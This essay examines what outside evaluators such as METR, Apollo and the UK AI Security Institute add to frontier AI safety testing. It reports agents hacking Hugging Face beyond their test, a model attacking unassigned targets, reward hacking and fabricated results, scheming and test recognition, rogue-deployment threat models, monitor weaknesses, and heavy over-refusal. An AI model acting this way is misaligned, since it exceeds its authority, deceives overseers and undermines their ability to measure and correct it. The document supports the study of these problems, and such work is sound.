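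METR and Anthropic disagreed about what the evidence meant for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had apparently been crossed.

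McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy, along with new safety and security measures. He also defended removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement on a question where the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

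METR's *Updates* also lists an October review of another section of the August report, the one on misalignment in high-stakes settings. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that review questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. All four of METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports therefore accepted that catastrophic risk was low. METR's March 2026 exercise inside Anthropic, the first of its kind according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, found previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

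### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face gave the first public warning when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, before any outside evaluator had examined the incident. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

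METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

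OpenAI's report and the outside investigation agreed on how many agents took part. OpenAI had already identified the culprit and begun to contain the agents, while METR focused on how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. An outside explanation of the agents' motives is useful because OpenAI has an interest in how people interpret those motives. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

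OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The outside findings appeared eight days later, so their publication could not have caused the pause. The investigators may still have influenced OpenAI privately.

### What the UK institute found in GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, through their software supply chain (the outside software they depended on). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent of runs (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

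OpenAI already knew that Astra was unusually good at hacking. On 1 September it classified the model as "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety framework, and said that only a small group of testers would get access to its full cyber abilities. The institute instead measured how often the model used those abilities beyond its instructions. A highly skilled model is less worrying if it stays within its task than if it picks its own targets.

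The institute published its results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have seen them earlier, since the institute had tested a pre-release version. Any influence the institute had on the limits on Astra came before the public knew its findings.

### Developers testing each other

In the summer of 2025, competitors OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Both reports were titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

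Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models followed the standing instructions in a system prompt well. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, which avoided many false answers but made the models less useful.

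A rival developer brings skilled staff, plenty of computing power and tests that the other company has not trained its models to pass. But it may share that company's assumptions, and it has a commercial interest in the result. The exchange covered models already on sale, so it could not have changed their original release. Both companies had to agree to take part, and competitors have good reasons not to show each other unreleased models or confidential records.

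### Decisions that followed in-house findings

In-house findings have had more visible consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The release was only weeks away, so the decision probably cost OpenAI a good deal.

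Anthropic also delayed a release, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He says that the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. In the meantime, it gave a limited group of partners access for defensive work. Amodei estimates that Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months because of the delay. thezvi quotes this account, which Amodei gave while defending Anthropic against criticism, and suspects that other considerations forced several of the decisions Amodei listed as having hurt the company.

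In-house findings understandably have more effect, since in-house teams start earlier and work closer to the people who decide on a release. But outside pressure may also have influenced those decisions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the Hugging Face incident had brought the company intense scrutiny, and the UK institute had found a similar tendency to exceed instructions in the previous Astra model. The institute's work may have made OpenAI look harder for the same problem in the next version, though OpenAI might have found it anyway.

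### Has an outside finding changed a release?

None of these cases shows that an outside finding alone stopped or delayed a release. Claude Opus 4 comes closest, because Apollo advised against deploying a version that Anthropic did not release. But Anthropic says it had already found the problem, and no public evidence shows that Apollo's advice changed the launch date.

Outside findings have altered products in smaller ways. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic credits government testers with finding a weakness that led it to redesign part of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) says US CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day. Both changes improved safety, although the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were found after its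 release.

Claims that outside evaluations influenced larger decisions are harder to check. OpenAI says third-party assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but the clearest change it describes is an improvement to the retraining test for gpt-oss. A developer might sincerely consider an outside report important even if it would have made the same decision without it.

Confidentiality terms can keep an evaluator's influence from becoming public. In sample terms published by OpenAI, confidential information includes an unreleased model's outputs and any work an evaluator produces by using it. The evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval to publish, and the agreement's terms are also confidential. An evaluator who persuaded OpenAI to fix a model before launch might therefore be unable to say so.

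Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Readers often cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. Such changes can make an evaluator look less influential than it was, or hide a warning that the developer ignored.

Much of the influence also happens in conversation. During the March review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered some of METR's objections privately, and METR dropped them. The public knows about this only because METR listed the objections anyway. Anthropic had the right to veto both the March and May reviews but allowed both to appear. The only redaction reworded one minor issue in the March review.

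Even complete records might not show who deserves the credit. In-house staff and outsiders may notice the same problem in the same week, or an outside report may help employees win an argument they were already having with their managers. A developer could help answer this by giving evaluators a sealed list of known problems before they start and publishing it alongside their findings. Readers could then see which problems the evaluators found that the company had missed, but not whether the company would have fixed the problems it already knew about.

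| Case | What the testers or reviewers could see | What they found | Did the in-house team already know? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | An early snapshot | Frequent scheming; Apollo advised against deploying it | Largely, according to Anthropic | Anthropic released a later version and reported better behaviour |
| METR and others, gpt-oss (2025) | Draft paper, details of the training data, trial transcripts | Gaps in the test method | Unclear | OpenAI adopted eight or nine of METR's 17 recommendations and published the weights |
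| METR, Opus 4.6 sabotage report (March 2026) | Unredacted report, internal review, answers from staff | Six significant and nine minor issues in the final review | In part | Anthropic revised the report; the model was already on sale |
| METR, Opus 4.6 research automation (May 2026) | Survey questions and other internal evidence | Weak survey evidence and one miscounted answer | Staff had the correct answer | METR expected Anthropic to correct the report |
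| METR, research at Anthropic (November 2026) | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Progress about twice as fast; Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold | Largely, on the speed | Anthropic promised its own analysis and new safety measures |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face (August 2026) | Six days at OpenAI, with limited data | How the agents cooperated and what seemed to motivate them | OpenAI had identified its agents as the attackers | OpenAI paused some training before the findings appeared |
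| UK institute, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Pre-release model without cyber safeguards | Unrequested attacks in 29.2 percent of simulated runs | It knew about the hacking ability; unclear on the tendency | OpenAI had already limited access; any private influence is unknown |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, mutual tests (2025) | Public models with some safeguards relaxed | Willingness to help with misuse; frequent refusals | Unclear | No effect on the original releases |
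| *For comparison:* OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | In-house access | Model did not reliably stay within its limits | Yes, it made the finding | OpenAI shelved the October release |
| *For comparison:* Anthropic, Mythos-class models (2026) | In-house access | Need for stronger cyber safeguards | Yes, by Amodei's account | Anthropic delayed general release from February to June |

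## What do outside evaluators add when they find nothing the developer missed?

Even when a developer learns nothing new from an outside evaluation, other people can. Governments, investors and rival companies can't see a developer's internal results, and they have reason to be wary of the ones it chooses to publish. An outside evaluator can also run the same test on several companies' models, or devise a method that in-house teams later copy. The best-known example is METR's chart of time horizons, which tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

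### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It doesn't measure how long the model can work alone, and models that succeed are usually several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR uses more than a hundred tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts so that one very slow attempt doesn't distort the result. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

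METR then connects the model to software that gives it tools, uses a small set of practice tasks to adjust the setup, and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs in total. Human reviewers check any runs that look like cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. It can be written like this:

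*Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. A model with a horizon of eight hours and a *k* of 1 would have a 20 percent chance of success on a 32-hour task and an 80 percent chance on a two-hour task. Its horizon would therefore be eight hours at a 50 percent success rate and two hours at an 80 percent success rate.

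Actual results don't follow the curve neatly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the doubling might have sped up since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

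The chart now has a large audience. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times profile reprinted in The Indian Express, describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over it while OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest score. The research group Epoch AI republishes the figures in *METR Time Horizons*. The figures also reach policymakers. When the International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, needed an early update, its leaders cited a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl attribute this to "one study" without naming METR, but they describe METR's measure.

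Developers' own figures don't allow the same comparison, because each company decides what to measure and what to release. However, after its May 2026 update, METR still had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Where the chart becomes unreliable

METR can measure a model well only if it has tasks that the model fails. Most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for February. That month, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying that the figure was very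 noisy. In May, METR added a warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so other people can look for errors. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

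*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady line on the chart needn't mean steady progress.

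Other critics dispute what the tasks represent. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and says the people whose times set the human baseline were a small, biased sample. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 percent success rate doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of current AI. METR accepts part of this criticism. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

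Developers' internal data also suggest that METR's figures shouldn't be read as a forecast of which jobs AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly misleads people about current AI. But both sets of figures can be right, because OpenAI was measuring ordinary work inside a company, while METR uses self-contained tasks with clear answers. Naam could use little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. A common outside test can fill this kind of gap.

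METR published a new version of its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

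### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a time horizon because the model cheated too often. The same sort of reward hacking had inflated METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run with the same agent software.

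The result depended on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving those runs out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

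METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so METR's assessment depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

OpenAI already knew that the model cheated. Its system card acknowledged instances of cheating and fabricated research results, according to R&D World. METR showed how much the cheating affected measurement. The highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest, which a reader who saw only one estimate could not have known.

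METR was also somewhat reassured by OpenAI's openness, reasoning that a company that had noticed and reported this much misbehaviour would probably notice something worse. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or may have recognised them without writing it down. METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them, and that an ordinary test before release couldn't rule this out.

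### A report on four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed the risk from AI agents that companies were using in their own work, whereas a time horizon describes one model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' reasoning, and answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

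METR mainly asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have made the deployment hard to shut down once the company made a serious effort to do so. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

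METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June draws on six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It also draws on published system cards and on incidents that the companies had reported privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It also found weaknesses in the systems companies use to monitor their agents.

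No single in-house team could have written this report, because the other three companies probably wouldn't have given a competitor access to their unreleased models and internal controls. Evidence from several companies also helps show how widespread a problem is. If agents deceive their users at several companies rather than just one, the cause is more likely to be methods the companies share than a mistake in one company's training.

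However, a government institute or another evaluator appointed by the companies might have produced the report instead of METR. There is a strong case for having some trusted outsider, but the case for METR in particular depends on the companies' willingness to work with it.

METR made concessions to get the companies to take part. Any company could leave the pilot without the public finding out, any time before it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise details, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, so readers learned much more about the four as a group than about which was the safest.

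When OpenAI submitted GPT-5.6 Sol for testing in June, it gave METR updated answers to the questionnaire from the pilot. In its progress report, METR credits the pilot with better evidence and a process that evaluators can repeat, but doesn't name any change that a company made in response.

### Methods that spread to developers

Outsiders can also influence in-house teams by giving them something to copy. The evidence for this is thinner than the claims suggest.

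One example is testing for autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other servers and obtains more computing power without help. ARC Evals, since renamed METR, wrote in a job advertisement, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, that "thanks to our work" people took it for granted that developers should test for this. It also wrote that AI companies had promised the White House to do so, and that several leading companies were building evaluation teams inspired by its work.

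That is the evaluator's own claim, in a text meant to attract applicants. A pledge to the White House shows that companies accepted the test, but not who persuaded them. The idea did spread beyond METR, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks how models perform on simplified versions of self-replication. Developers worried about losing control of a model would probably have developed a similar test eventually. The early work by ARC Evals may have led to the test sooner, perhaps by a year or more, but nobody has shown by how much.

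Responsible scaling policies are a more important case. In such a policy, a company promises that if a model reaches a certain level of danger, the company will pause until it has certain safeguards. ARC Evals says that Anthropic credited it for Anthropic's policy, and that OpenAI then committed to a similar one. In September 2023, METR published an account of what these policies should contain. By February 2025, its list of companies with published safety policies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

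If Anthropic did give that credit, it is better evidence than an evaluator's opinion of itself, though the account of it also comes from ARC Evals. Companies under pressure from governments would probably have published some kind of safety policy anyway, but they might not have chosen one that ties specific tests to specific actions, so an outsider could have made a real difference there. The later policies are harder to credit to METR because each new company could copy its competitors.

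The UK institute's testing software, Inspect, is open source, so anyone can use it. METR (2026) called it "widely-adopted" in its January update to the time horizon. Apollo Research uses Inspect, but it is an outside evaluator, so its choice is little evidence of what developers would choose, since they have the engineers to build their own testing software. In-house teams would gain mainly if they and outside evaluators ran the same tests in the same format, because each could then check the other's results. METR has also released its own software, Hawk, which runs large numbers of evaluations at once, and says at least one government unit uses it.

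OpenAI's internal research measure also resembles METR's, since both sort tasks by how long they would take a person. OpenAI may have borrowed the idea, but it is an obvious way to describe difficulty to people who don't work in AI.

### Does measurement change decisions?

One objection to this kind of work is that it informs researchers without changing anyone's decisions. Safety researchers may plan better because they know roughly what models can do. But developers and investors are best placed to act on a chart of models' rising abilities, and it may simply encourage them to spend more. The New York Times profile gives some support to this worry, describing companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that those abilities keep rising. On this view, talented evaluators should spend less time measuring general ability and more on tests that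 show a developer what to fix.

The profile can't show that the chart caused the spending, since companies had plenty of other reasons to build data centres. Still, the objection is strong against the time horizon on its own, because no reader of the chart has to do anything when a model's time horizon reaches 16 hours.

One thing outside evaluators add is credibility with people who don't trust the companies. After METR reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, several prominent forecasters revised their predictions. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, finds this exasperating, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months. He notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that even METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up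 of at least 1.5 times. His complaint is good evidence for the value of outsiders, because it shows that informed people had heard the claim from the companies and had not fully believed it. Legislators want such evidence too, and in September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on incidents involving AI agents.

A measurement can change a decision, as well as people's beliefs, when someone has promised in advance to act on it. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company planned that by then it would have made its models harder to steal and would be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached the threshold. METR's estimate of the speed-up put the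 company roughly at it, so the measurement was relevant to a commitment Anthropic had already made.

METR is now trying to make more of its work useful in this way. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce public evidence on three questions: what their internal incidents reveal about their models, whether agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up research. OpenAI goes further on the third question, saying the law should require AI companies to track and publish indicators of this speedup. Even then, a company would only have to report the indicators, unless the law or its own policy also said what it must do when they get too high.

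## How much do limited access and process friction cost?

An outside evaluator can test only what a developer lets it access, for as long as the developer allows. In early 2024, developers allowed very little access. METR ran pilots in early 2023 but seems to have had no special access to new models for the rest of that year or the following spring. Google DeepMind was the one known exception. It shared two Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the UK institute, but did not let them fine-tune the models. The leading American developers had promised the White House that outsiders would probe their models for weaknesses, but this usually meant inviting a few specialists to test a model for about ten hours each. A team like METR's might spend thousands of hours building its tests before it had access to the model.

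Developers now share much more. Evaluators still lose time and information at almost every step between signing a contract and publishing a result.

### Before testing starts

Before an outside evaluation starts, the developer and the evaluator have to agree on terms. Brundage and colleagues found that these evaluations usually run under one-off, confidential contracts that even regulators rarely see, so outsiders cannot tell how long the negotiations take. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect common standards to shorten the negotiations.

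The developer also has to protect its secrets. It may need temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, or a reading room on its own premises. The employees who know how to set these up may not have time. The evaluator has to show that it can handle confidential material before it receives any. If the developer waits until a model is nearly ready to start these preparations, less time remains for testing.

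### Days instead of weeks

The European code of practice says that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. Developers have rarely allowed that long. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods that companies and evaluators have made public. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the individual figures call for some caution.

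| Model | Evaluator | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | Several outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
| o1-mini and o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 12 days and 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
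| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | First access four weeks before release; three weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK institute | At most 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 are consistent if OpenAI was counting working days. OpenAI gave METR the longest documented window, yet it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that no outside evaluator had had continuous access for more than three weeks.

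Testing time in the table has both risen and fallen. METR had much longer with GPT-5 than with o1-preview a year earlier, but the UK institute's time fell from eight days to three working days between one version of Claude Opus and the next. Some testers also said they were getting days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Many evaluations have no published duration, so the ones in the table may not be typical.

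Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given one to three weeks can use existing tests to find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. METR described similar limits in its testing of o3. It said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* that it had tried the model only with simple agent software and expected more effort to produce higher scores. METR added that capability tests before release were "not a sufficient risk management strategy" by themselves.

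Apollo gave no formal assessment at all of Claude Opus 4.6, because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. It had received one version of the model on 24 January and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

Usage caps can further limit how much testing evaluators can do in the time they have. Axios reports that researchers often share a single access point with other testers and quickly reach its cap. Suppose that each of the 1,000 or so runs in a METR time-horizon evaluation used five million tokens, the budget beyond which METR found little improvement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To finish in a week, METR would need about 500,000 tokens a minute, day and night. A developer can fix this by raising the cap, without revealing anything more about the model.

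### A model that changes before release

Extra time helps only if the evaluator tests a model close to the one the public will get. METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. Charnock and colleagues point out that a four-week window can make this problem worse, because the developer may change the model considerably during that time.

An evaluator could start its longest tests on an early version and repeat the most important ones on the final model. SecureBio assessed two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in its eight days. However, the repeat tests have to happen just before launch, when the company has the least time. Changes also continue after release, and Brundage and colleagues found that companies often update their systems without letting outside evaluators reassess them.

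Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, thinks the release date is the wrong deadline. He wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" because a capable model with bad goals could already do harm during training or internal tests.

### What a black-box test can miss

Charnock and colleagues place grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. It gives evaluators a limited view of the model's internals and lets them fine-tune the model on their own data.

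Black-box tests can understate risk because they rely on sampling. For example, if a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it, but a criminal who kept asking eventually would. With grey-box access, the evaluator could read the model's log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word was, and estimate the chance of a dangerous answer with far fewer attempts.

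A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a particular phrase, which an evaluator is unlikely to type by chance. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe how evaluators can search for such triggers using a model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input or the weights. Evaluators limited to black-box testing see only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can't use this method.

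Safety training can stop a model from showing an ability without removing it, and fine-tuning often brings the ability back. Fine-tuning access is therefore especially useful to evaluators if customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves, or if someone might steal the weights.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box results have become much less reliable because models can now recognise tests, and a deceptive model could behave well until its release. Apollo's main evidence comes from a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of o3. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when they removed passages where it considered whether it was being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such passages. An evaluator who could only send prompts and read answers could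 not have run this experiment.

Reading a model's reasoning helps, but it shows only what the model writes down. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that the model recognised a test without saying so at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for recognition it put into words. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test recognition in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

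Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have at least the model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tuning access, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company can make a model less aware that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do so too. Apollo wrote the proposal with AVERI, Brundage's organisation, and both would benefit from deeper access. But the o3 experiment is strong evidence that ordinary tests can make a model look better behaved than it is.

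Companies don't necessarily have to hand over their weights to give outside evaluators more access. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, seeing a model's raw reasoning counts as black-box access, while fine-tuning and reading activations are grey-box. A company could also use its own interface to let evaluators control the model's awareness of being tested. Apollo's most practical proposal is that outsiders should normally get the same kinds of access the in-house team used, since the company will already have built the tools.

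### Taking the developer's word

When evaluators can't check something themselves, they have to ask the company. METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on OpenAI's assurances that it had not trained the model in a way that would encourage the model to hide its reasoning, had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

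Asking the company is much better than not asking. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading. Access to GPT-5's reasoning also helped METR catch many cases of cheating and judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But if a company's answer is wrong, perhaps because the employee who wrote it didn't know about another team's work, the outside evaluator's conclusion will include the same error.

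METR did not assess whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might sabotage work at OpenAI, explaining that a convincing answer might require much deeper collaboration with the company.

Even useful advice from the developer takes time to check. In May 2026, OpenAI said it was asking outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own software for coding agents. Six months earlier, METR had estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour with Codex, compared with about two hours and 40 minutes with METR's software. Technical problems kept METR from testing the model with both on the same tasks, so it could not compare them properly before publishing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex.

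### From draft to publication

The developer may also review the text. METR describes the terms for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in unusual detail. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report for confidential information and would not judge its conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and it can freely publish anything that relies only on information that is now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

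In at least one earlier case, the review removed fairly little. Lucas Sato of METR says that METR redacted details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI from its GPT-5 report. He says none of this affected the conclusions. However, the redactions did remove some of the evidence readers would need to check METR's interpretation of the reasoning.

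The public may also have to wait for an evaluator's findings. According to METR, its evaluation of GPT-4o appeared on 7 August 2024, nearly three months after OpenAI launched the model. Its GPT-5 report came out on the day of that model's release. Researchers and governments can still use a late report, but it can't help customers decide whether to start using a model.

### What outside testing costs developers

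Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. A leak could reveal an unreleased product or show criminals how to get around its safeguards. Log-probabilities help evaluators, but a competitor could use them to work out a model's size and architecture. An outsider with access to activations and gradients might even recover some of the weights. A dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another, although experience across companies is part of what makes outside evaluators useful.

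Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think companies can manage the risk with measures that other industries already use. Tlaie and Farrell are more worried about remote testing, because governments and other sophisticated attackers might try to steal a model or tamper with the evaluation. They would prefer evaluators to work on the company's premises but think this isn't currently feasible. They discuss several alternatives, including secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where an evaluator could study a model without being able to copy it. Enclaves still have practical problems, such as requiring all parties to be online at the same time.

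Outside tests also take up employees' time. Anthropic said its early work with METR required significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff. Ordinary access to a model probably shouldn't need so much help once a company has a working system for it, but fine-tuning access, fault-finding and questions about training data all need people who know the model. Those people are likely to be busy just before a launch.

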